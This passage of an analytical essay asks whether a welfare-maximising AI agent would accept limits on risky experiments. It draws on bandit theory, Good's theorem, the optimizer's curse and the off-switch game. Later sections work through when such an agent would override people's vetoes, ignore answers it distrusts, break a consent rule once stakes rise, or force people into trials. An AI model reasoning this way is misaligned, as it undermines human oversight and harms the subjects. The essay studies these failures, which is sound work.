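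Γ depends on how much the agent can infer about one policy from trying another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Γ is at most 1/2 when every period reveals how all the policies would have done, and at most half the number of policies when trying one reveals nothing about the rest. With 1,024 policies and a million periods, the bound is about 1,900 units in the first case and 60,000 in the second, although the agent has 10 bits to learn in both. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the bound to problems that include variables the agent can't manipulate.

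A one-off budget of 10 bits would be enough only if the best policy stayed the same. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) replaces the entropy with a rate per period. If there is a 1% chance each month that the best policy changes, the agent needs about 0.18 bits a month to keep up, or 10 bits roughly every four and a half years.

### Settling for a good policy

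An agent that doesn't insist on the best policy has less to learn. If it picks at random from the top 128 of 1,024 policies, it needs only log₂(1,024/128) = 3 bits of information.

The saving in trials can be much larger. If a single try reveals exactly how good a policy is, and the agent can recognise a top-128 policy, it will need about 8 tries on average to find one. It would have to try every policy on the list to be sure of finding the best.

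Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, show that Thompson sampling can do badly without it. When there are far more options than periods, some untested option is almost certainly better than any the agent has tried, so Thompson sampling keeps trying new ones. If each period counts for 99.99% as much as the one before and the number of options grows without limit, its expected regret is 5,000 units. A version that settles for the first good enough option has regret of at most 100 units.

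They also simulated an agent choosing among 400 advertisements over 50 periods. Each advertisement's revenue depended partly on features it shared with others and partly on an effect of its own. Over 2,000 runs, the satisficing agent earned an average of 1.21 per period, compared with 0.67 for Thompson sampling. A satisficing agent that ignored the shared features earned only 0.79, so most of the gain came from combining satisficing with learning from similar advertisements.

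This is a good argument for an impatient agent. Suppose the values of the 1,024 policies range evenly from 0 to 1. A typical policy in the top 128 is then worth about 0.06 less per period than the best one. Testing the rest of the list would yield about 440 units less than sticking to that policy, so the full search is better if the agent will use the result for more than about 7,000 periods. A welfare-maximising agent with a long future would prefer to search the whole list.

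### Letting the agent choose its target

In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent work out how modest its target should be. They use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about how far a message can be compressed if some errors are acceptable. Here the "message" is the state of the world, and the rate-distortion function R(D) is the least information an agent needs if its choices may fall short of the best by D on average. In the example, R(D) drops from 10 bits at D = 0 to 3 bits or fewer at D = 0.06.

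The agent chooses the target with the lowest value of

information needed + β × (expected squared shortfall),

and recalculates it as it learns. The designers choose β. If β is very large, the agent aims for the best option, as in Thompson sampling. As β approaches zero, the agent needs no information and picks options at random. An agent with little to learn is therefore not necessarily a cautious one, since it could be as likely to run a drastic programme as an established one.

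If β = T/Γ, regret over T periods is at most

2√(Γ × I × T) + 2Tε,

where I is the information a target requires, in nats, and ε is its root-mean-square shortfall. The bound holds for every possible target, so the most favourable one sets the guarantee. The loss from aiming low grows in proportion to T, while the loss from learning grows only with √T. In the hard case, where trying one policy reveals nothing about the others, the top-128 target gives the better guarantee for up to about 140,000 periods. After that, aiming for the best does.

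Arumugam and Van Roy tested the method on bandits with 50 and 250 options, with 10 runs for each setting. At some values of β, the agent found the best option faster than Thompson sampling. At lower values, it often settled sooner on a slightly worse option. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, then combined these targets with information-directed sampling. On bandits with 50 options, this brought small gains over ordinary information-directed sampling when rewards were 0 or 1, and none when they had Gaussian noise. The theory in *Deciding What to Learn* excludes delayed consequences, which most drastic experiments would have. The follow-up paper leaves practical targets for full reinforcement learning to future work.

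Aiming for the best can cause large losses as well as waste time. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, describe an agent that can switch on any number of measures from an endless list. The effects add up, and each comes from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the measures do any good. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for every measure and switches on all those with positive guesses. If the list had 1,000 untried measures, it would switch on about 159 at once and expect to lose 159 units, because the guesses are unrelated to the real effects and each untried measure still has an expected effect of −1. The expected loss grows without limit as the list gets longer. Considering only a fixed number of measures avoids this, but the agent eventually has almost nothing useful left to learn.

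### Bits do not measure harm

Suppose health officials think it equally likely that a disease has died out or is still circulating. Settling the question would give them one bit of information, however they did it. A search of hospital archives might settle it. Withdrawing the vaccine worldwide and waiting for cases would also settle it, but could start an epidemic.

Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that every bit costs the same to send in communication, but that the cost of learning a bit by experiment "may vary widely". Their regret bound accounts for this through Γ, not through the number of bits. The bound also assumes that rewards vary by at most 1 unit. If they could vary by 1,000, the bound would be 1,000 times as large, but the agent would still have 10 bits to learn.

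A cap on bits can even favour the more drastic of two plans. Suppose the cap is one bit and the agent wants to know whether the health programme works. It could try the programme on 100 people in each of 100 towns, for an expected loss of 1,000 units. These trials would also reveal something about each town, such as whether people prefer morning or evening appointments. If both answers are equally likely in every town, the agent learns 101 bits and breaks the cap. Giving the programme to all one million people at once, and recording only whether total welfare went up, yields exactly one bit. The cap permits this plan, although its expected loss is 100,000 units.

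Designers could pool the results before the agent sees them, or count only the information about whether the programme works. Both plans would then use one bit, but the cap would still not rule out the drastic one. Bad instruments would make the drastic plan even easier to fit under a cap, since treating everyone would then yield less information and do just as much harm.

It isn't always clear how to count the bits, either. Zhu and Van Roy point out that if an option's value can be any number between 0 and 1, and a single try reveals it exactly, the agent gains infinite information. Yet choosing among 1,024 options never takes more than 10 bits. A cap on all information would therefore forbid that one try, even though it is harmless. If the cap counted only information that helps the agent choose, a limit of 10 bits would be too high to rule out any experiment.

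Some recent work explicitly limits the information an agent can get. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) caps the rate at which information reaches the agent. To find an upper limit on the agent's performance, it assumes that a genie provides all the permitted information at the start, so the agent doesn't have to experiment. In *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025), an automated experimenter has a fixed budget of work, which limits the total it can learn. Unpredictable outcomes lower that limit further. A budget like this would restrain an agent if its dangerous experiments took a lot of work, but releasing a microbe takes very little.

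### Caps on subjects, harm and questions

A cap on the number of trials gives the agent a reason to make each one bigger. A cap on the total number of subjects across all trials avoids this, and people can easily check it in advance. If the cap applied to each trial separately, an agent like Russell's could test a million compounds on 100 people each.

But the number of subjects doesn't measure how badly the trial might hurt them or whether the harm could spread to others. A low limit can also leave trials too small to reveal rare harms.

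Capping expected harm accounts for severity directly, but a limit of 1,000 units would permit both the trial on 10,000 people and an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units. Designers who want to prevent the second experiment also need to cap the worst plausible loss.

A list of permitted questions restricts what the agent may find out, but not how it finds out. Almost anyone's list would include "Which compound cures cancer?", and the system in Russell's example gave everyone tumours to answer it. Banning a question, such as how a city would behave in a famine, could still be useful if only a terrible experiment could answer it. But an agent might learn the answer to a banned question by accident during a permitted trial.

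### A modest target together with caps

I think the most coherent budget combines a modest learning target with caps on total harm, the worst plausible loss and the number of subjects. The agent stops when it reaches the target, and the caps limit what it may do before then. Without the caps, the agent could still test its eight or so policies on everybody, and without the target it might use up the whole budget and still be far from finding the best policy.

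Suppose that testing one of the 1,024 policies takes 100 subjects and clearly shows whether it is in the top 128, and that the cap is 10,000 subjects. The agent can then test 100 policies. The chance that these include the best policy is under 10%, but the chance that they include none of the top 128 is less than two in a million. On average, the agent needs about 800 subjects to find a policy in the top 128.

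A modest target can also make very bad runs less likely. If an algorithm's expected regret against the best option grows only logarithmically with time, it can't also make extreme losses very rare. But *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm that makes extreme shortfalls below a modest target very rare and keeps the expected total shortfall below a constant however long the agent runs.

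Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, come close to this combination. Their agent has a target for average reward and a fixed budget for each resource it uses. It works as follows:

1. Hold back part of each budget in case of bad luck.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, average its choices into one candidate policy, and mix in some periods of doing nothing.
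3. Keep using the candidate as long as the lower confidence bound on its reward stays above the target and the upper confidence bounds on its resource use stay within budget. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If some policy meets the target within the budgets, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant. A good period can't make up for a bad one, although it can under an allowance against a baseline. In simulations of a shop setting prices with limited stock, the method performed as the theory predicts.

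Feng and colleagues have computing power and purchasing budgets in mind, but designers could try treating harm as a resource. The model would then exclude the worst cases by assumption, because the agent can't use more than 1 unit of any resource in a single period. The agent learns how much harm an option does only by trying it, and has to stop only after exceeding a budget. The budgets grow in proportion to the length of the run, so an agent with a long future could do a lot of harm in total.

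None of these designs, from Russo and Van Roy's to Feng and colleagues', caps harm to test subjects or specifies who should set such a cap. An agent that set its own cap would choose the figure that maximised expected welfare, so the cap would not change what it did. A vote might not protect the subjects either, because once people know who the subjects are, the bystanders who stand to gain from the health trial outnumber them by 99 to 1.

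The designs also don't provide a way to estimate harm before the first trial. The agent's estimate depends on how accurate its world-models are. If each subject in a bad health programme really loses 100 units instead of 1.2, the agent would find out only by running the trial. Starting with ten people would limit the loss to 1,000 units, as long as the harm appeared quickly and stayed with those ten. If the harm took decades to appear or could spread to other people, ten subjects might be too many.

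## Would an agent maximising global welfare accept limits on what it can learn?

A limit removes some of an agent's options, and the best of those left can't be better than the best of the original set. So if nothing else changes, a limit can never raise expected welfare by the agent's own estimate, and it will often lower it. This holds whether the limit is a pessimistic rule, an allowance against a baseline or a cap on test subjects.

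The agent could still have reasons to accept a limit. People may treat it better if it is limited, it may doubt its own future judgement, or it may be unsure what welfare is.

### Good's theorem

The case for refusing limits is clearest when information is free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent never does worse on average by taking free information before it decides. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and to unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey.

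Let a\* be the action that looks best on present evidence, and let P(o) be the probability of observing o. The proof goes like this:

1. After any observation, the agent can still choose a\*. So max over a of E(W | a, o) ≥ E(W | a\*, o).
2. Multiply both sides by P(o), and add up over all the possible observations.
3. The right-hand side is now E(W | a\*), the value of choosing immediately. The left-hand side is the value of observing first, so observing first is at least as good.

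Observing first is strictly better if there is any chance that the observation would make a\* no longer the best choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax system for each state will do at least as well as one that picks a single system for the whole country.

The theorem is about averages, so true information can still mislead in a particular case. In one of Pettigrew's examples, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average. Someone who learns only that it isn't raining will go out, and will regret it if it's windy. But before they know the weather, it's a good idea to find out whether it's raining, because that raises the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

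Good's proof needs several conditions:

- The information is free. Getting it uses up no welfare, time or opportunities, and doesn't change what the agent's actions would do.
- The agent will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, and it is certain of both.
- The possible observations don't overlap, so exactly one of them is true.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates a failure of the first condition with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello, who has to keep a match dry until they need it, says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. A drastic experiment can likewise destroy what it was meant to protect, as when an agent infects the last healthy island to find out whether the islanders are immune.

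Ahmed and Salow give a case where the observations overlap. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a quick glance narrows its position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent is left with 52, 53 and 54, so it becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer. If it can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar, it should refuse to look, because after a glance it would buy the losing bet. Philosophers disagree about whether real evidence works this way, since an agent that knew exactly what its evidence was could work out the true position.

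### The shadow price of a limit

A limit's shadow price is the welfare the agent thinks it forgoes by obeying the limit. Economists usually use the term for the gain per unit from relaxing a limit slightly. A ban on testing the health programme on 10,000 people has a shadow price of 494,000 units. If hospital records could settle the question without a trial, a ban on reading them would have a shadow price of 500,000 units.

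The agent loses nothing by accepting a limit it has no wish to exceed. If it thought the programme had only a 1% chance of being good, it would skip the trial anyway, so it could willingly accept the ban.

The welfare lost by accepting a limit can rise steeply with the size of the population. The table shows this loss for a cap of 10,000 subjects, under the square-root rule for trial sizes with both constants set to 1.

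| Population | Best trial size | Shadow price of the cap | Gain from allowing one more subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 810,000 | 99 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 98,010,000 | 9,999 |

Even in the last row, each person loses less than a ten-thousandth of a unit because of the cap. Most people would gladly accept that loss to avoid living under an agent that runs trials on a million people at a time. But the agent adds up everyone's losses, so it counts the cap as a loss of 98 million units.

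Limits on what the agent may do also affect what it wants to learn. If it could never extend the health programme beyond the trial's subjects, the result would change no decision, and the agent wouldn't want the trial. Whitmeyer proves that taking away useful actions can't make information more valuable for every starting belief and every kind of evidence. It can make particular findings more valuable, though. If the doctor treating the injured hand could no longer prescribe gentle exercises, for instance, she would have more use for a slightly informative scan. Restricting what the agent may do with the results doesn't reduce the loss, since a ban on extending the programme would lose the same 494,000 units as a ban on the trial.

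### Costs and mistaken estimates

Good's theorem doesn't imply that an agent should run every trial, because trials have downsides. As Pettigrew explains, the agent can subtract what it loses by getting evidence from what it gains. But the figure of 494,000 units is already net of the expected harm to the subjects. Such losses explain why an agent would stop experimenting at a point it chooses, though they don't give it a reason to accept a lower limit from somebody else.

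The possibility of errors in its estimates gives the agent a better reason to accept limits. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. That option is likely to be overestimated, like the useless treatment with the best average in the hospital records.

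Their simplest illustration, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. The disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 2 with 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and to nearly 5 with a million. It is smaller when the options' true values are far apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some wrong figures, but this pattern remained.

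The shadow price of a limit is vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose an agent is considering 1,000 worthless trials, and its estimates of their value have a standard error of 100,000 units. The best-looking trial will typically seem to be worth about 320,000 units. The agent will therefore think that banning this trial would lose a lot of welfare, when it would lose none.

The curse can also lead an agent to the wrong choice when some estimates are less reliable than others, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, citing a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu. Estimates for drastic experiments tend to be the least reliable because there is usually little evidence about them.

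Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to adjust its estimates by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values of programmes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent should then multiply each estimate by

1/(1 + error²),

where "error" is the estimate's standard error. A familiar programme with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 comes down to 1.2. A drastic one with an estimate of 4 and an error of 3 comes down to 0.4, so the agent prefers the familiar one.

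An agent that corrects its estimates properly won't be disappointed on average, and the curse gives it no further reason to accept a limit. This reply is good, but it depends on knowing how much the true values vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, notes that the correction is guaranteed to work only if the agent's prior beliefs match the true distribution. In the example of three worthless options, an agent that assumed the true values had a standard deviation of 1 would halve its estimates and still expect 0.42 from the best option. *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes advisers on charitable giving who believe that people can rarely make this adjustment by explicit calculation. Interventions that nobody has tried have no track record from which to work out the right adjustment.

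The agent can also allow for this doubt. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its model of the health trial is wrong, in which case the trial would lose 1.2 million units. The trial then has an expected value of about −71,000 units, so the agent will decline it without being told to.

So a limit adds something only if the agent expects to make mistakes later that it won't notice at the time. Skyrms gives two fanciful cases. One is a prisoner who is about to have a worm put in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who updates his beliefs correctly and then picks the worst option.

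*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that AI agents would have more ordinary reasons for such doubts. No known method can efficiently perform, or even approximate, Bayesian updating in every case, and any physical system can malfunction. An agent that gives even a small probability to updating wrongly should turn down free information when facing some decisions. Such an agent might welcome a limit on its future self.

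### Firm rules for fallible agents

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a similar idea into a moral theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In his two-level utilitarianism, people should use "critical" thinking to work out which rules would have the best results if everyone made a habit of following them. Most of the time, they should think at the "intuitive" level and follow those rules without recalculating, because they are usually short of time and information and easily convince themselves that an exception in their own favour would be best for everybody.

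A rule against experimenting on people without their consent is a good candidate. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions an agent calculates that overriding consent would gain 1,000 units. It is right 95% of the time, and otherwise it does 30,000 units of harm. The average result of overriding consent is then

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 30,000 = −550 units,

so a firm rule saves 550,000 units over the 1,000 occasions. Allowing exceptions for clear cases wouldn't help, because every one of these cases looked clear to the agent. Southam was also confident that his cancer injections would do no lasting harm.

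The rule is worth following only if the agent is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, following it would lose 690,000 units. Hare recognised this problem and imagined an "archangel" with superhuman powers of thought and knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need the intuitive level. A superintelligent agent could conclude that Hare's argument for firm rules doesn't apply to it.

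The agent might be wrong about its own reliability, because it judges that with the same reasoning that may be at fault. An agent with a hidden flaw could feel as sure of itself as one whose reasoning is sound. A record of how its past predictions turned out would be better evidence, but for the first experiment of its kind, the agent won't have a record of similar cases.

### Trust and consent

The argument that removing options can't help assumes that nothing else changes. In practice, people respond to what an agent is allowed to do. A patient may avoid a hospital that is free to enrol her in a trial without asking, even if it never does so. The hospital can win her trust by giving up that option.

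The health trial is valuable because, if the programme works, the other 990,000 people will take part in it. For every 1% of them who refuse, the trial's expected value falls by 4,950 units. Suppose forcing people into the trial, rather than recruiting volunteers, would produce results sooner and so gain 20,000 units. That gain would disappear if the coercion made just over 4% of the 990,000 refuse the programme.

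The agent also has to consider future trials. If it expects to run 100 more, each as valuable as this one, they are worth 49.4 million units in total. Forcing people into this trial would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of a permanent shutdown by more than one percentage point, because the expected loss from future trials would exceed the value of this one.

The need to keep people's trust is probably the strongest reason for a welfare-maximising agent to accept a rule on consent, and it doesn't require the agent to doubt its own judgement. But the agent would respect consent only to keep people's cooperation, so the reason weakens if people are unlikely to find out what the agent has done, or if it no longer needs their help. An agent that depends on doctors, volunteers and public funding has much more to lose from distrust than one that can run its own laboratories and hospitals.

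### Agents that can rationally decline information

Some philosophers think a rational agent can care about risk in ways that expected utility leaves out. Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%, so the agent gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

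Such an agent may refuse free information. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives this example, which uses r(p) = p².

| State | Probability | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

On present evidence, the agent values the first gamble at 0.28 and the second at 0.14, so it picks the first. Suppose it can find out for free whether C is true. If C is true, both gambles pay nothing. If C is false, the agent will value the first at 1.11 and the second at 1.22, so it will switch. Looking therefore has the same results as choosing the second gamble now. The agent values that gamble at only 0.14, so it would rather not look. An expected-utility agent would prefer the second gamble from the start and wouldn't mind looking.

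In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which the possible gains from good evidence don't always outweigh. Campbell-Moore and Salow's *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable when the aim is to form accurate beliefs.

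Agents with imprecise probabilities can behave in the same way. Pettigrew describes the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose an agent judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, as the pessimistic agents in bandit problems judge options by their lower bounds. It prefers a bet on "yellow or black", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, to one on "yellow or red", whose chance could be as low as one-third.

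If the agent learns that the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will switch to "yellow or red", because there might be no black balls. Before looking, it can foresee ending up with the results of the bet it likes less, so it would pay not to find out.

However, agents like these decline only certain pieces of information, and the health trial isn't one of them. With r(p) = p², the trial is worth

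−12,000 + 0.25 × 1,012,000 = 241,000 units.

The trial is worth about half as much to this agent as to an ordinary welfare-maximising agent, but the agent still has a strong reason to run it. The agent would decline only if it gave less than 1.2% weight to a 50% chance of success.

Ye also shows that risk-weighted agents needn't refuse free information. A "resolute" agent sticks to whichever plan looked best beforehand. In the example with the two gambles, it could look and then choose the first gamble regardless of what it saw, so looking would do no harm. Ye argues that more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to be resolute.

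### When the agent is unsure what welfare is

An agent may know all the medical facts and still be unsure how bad it is for someone to be an unwilling test subject. This uncertainty can give the agent a reason to let people overrule it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. A robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person approve or reject it. Rejection amounts to switching the robot off. Neth recounts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

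If the person approves an action exactly when it benefits them, the robot never does worse on average by deferring, and it does better if it thinks the action could either help or harm them. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident about which it will be. If the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking immediately is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5.

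Neth has two objections. The first is that Rob may not value learning if it is averse to risk or ambiguity, or if it isn't certain to update correctly. Designers might build a risk-averse agent on purpose, since many people are averse to risk, and then find that it avoids learning about their preferences.

The second is that Rob may not trust the answer. Alice could be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, or Rob could mishear her. In the case where asking is worth 40.5, Rob should book without asking if her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If her answer is wrong 2% of the time, Rob might still listen to her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

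This behaviour is reasonable if Rob's prior beliefs are. But the point of the off-switch game was to make a robot safe even if its designers couldn't specify what people want, and Neth argues that specifying the right prior is probably just as hard. Designers could make Rob assume that people never mislead it, but an agent with such a poor understanding of people would be bad at many tasks. Neth is most concerned about irreversible changes, such as a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange, because a single failure to defer could then be a disaster.

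The same reasoning applies to the health trial. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an involuntary trial is worth 494,000 units, but gives a 5% chance to the view that forcing people to take part is so bad that the trial would lose 2 million units. Going ahead is then worth 369,300 units on average. If people would veto the trial exactly when it was wrong, letting them decide would be worth 469,300. The agent should defer to them if it thinks they are wrong less than about 17.6% of the time. If it were 99% sure that the trial was worthwhile, that threshold would fall to about 3.9%.

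But uncertainty about welfare can also be a reason to investigate people. In this example, learning which view is right is worth 100,000 units, so the agent would accept a fair amount of harm to find out. It would probably begin by asking people, since asking does little harm. If it doubted their answers, it might learn more by forcing 100 people into a small trial and measuring how much they suffered. If the view that this is very bad for them is right, the trial would do about 25,000 units of harm, but with a 5% chance that it is right, the expected harm is only about 1,250 units. Doubting people's honesty therefore makes the agent less willing to defer to them and more interested in experimenting on them.

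Neth also mentions the worry that an agent trying to satisfy people's preferences might have an incentive to change those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Keeping a limit when the stakes rise

An agent may have good reason to accept a limit at first and good reason to drop it later. Suppose accepting a rule on consent would gain the agent public cooperation worth 200,000 units of welfare, with a 1% chance that obeying the rule will eventually lead to a loss of 10 million units. The expected loss is 100,000 units, so the agent accepts the rule.

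If that day comes, the loss from keeping the rule is certain rather than 1% likely. In this example, the agent would lose 10 million units by keeping the rule and at most 200,000 in future cooperation by breaking it, so it prefers to break it. An earlier promise matters to the agent only through its effects on the future. People who understand this have less reason to trust the agent, so the cooperation that made the rule attractive may never happen.

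A resolute agent of the kind Ye describes would keep to the rule because it was part of the best plan beforehand. A welfare-maximising agent might initially wish that it could be resolute. But unless its designers build it that way, it will choose again when the time comes to act, by comparing expected welfare.

The agent does have one good reason to hesitate before breaking a limit, because it is most likely to have overestimated the benefit when that benefit seems largest. Suppose that a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, that the agent always recognises it, and that on 1% of other days it wrongly thinks there is one. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real. If breaking the limit gains 10 million units of welfare in a real emergency and loses 2 million in a false one, breaking it at every alarm would lose about 900,000 units per alarm on average, so the agent should keep it.

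This protection also fails if the stakes are high enough. If breaking the rule would gain 100 million units in a real emergency, breaking it would gain about 7 million units on average, even with ten false alarms for every real emergency. An agent that thinks delay is causing millions of deaths, or that humanity might go extinct, could easily estimate gains this large.

### Limits inside and outside the objective

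Designers can write a limit into the agent's objective, or other people can impose one from outside. Suppose the designers make the agent count coercing each unwilling subject as a loss of 50 units. Forcing 10,000 people into the health trial then adds a loss of 500,000 units, slightly more than the trial's value of 494,000. The agent no longer wants an involuntary trial, though it would still like to run one with volunteers. The ban on involuntary trials has no shadow price, because the agent loses nothing under its own objective by obeying it.

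But a large enough benefit can outweigh a fixed penalty. In a population of 20 million, the same trial would be worth nearly 10 million units, so the agent would accept the 500,000-unit penalty and go ahead. An infinite penalty would make the agent ignore welfare altogether, because almost everything it does has some tiny chance of leading to an involuntary trial, and it would care only about minimising that chance.

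It also matters whose conduct the objective covers. If the agent counts coercion by anybody as a loss, it has a reason to force 10,000 people into a trial when this stops somebody else from forcing 20,000. Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". Designers can avoid it with a strict rule about the agent's own conduct. The agent first excludes any action that has more than a certain chance of coercing people, then chooses the best of the rest. The rule holds however high the stakes get, but an agent that follows it will sometimes reject the action with the highest expected welfare, so it isn't strictly a welfare-maximising agent.

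A limit imposed from outside doesn't change the agent's objective. The agent still values the forbidden trial at 494,000 units and would run it if people lifted the ban. Such a limit can work without the agent's agreement, but only if people are able and willing to enforce it.

An outside limit can nevertheless change the mind of an agent that is unsure what welfare is. People's decision to ban involuntary trials is evidence about how much they dislike being forced to take part. In the example where the agent gave a 5% chance to the view that such a trial would lose 2 million units, the trial stops being worthwhile once that chance rises above about 20%. If the ban raises the agent's estimate that far, the agent will agree with the limit. An agent that was already certain how much coercion matters would learn nothing about welfare from the ban, and would still count the full welfare loss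 from not running the trial.
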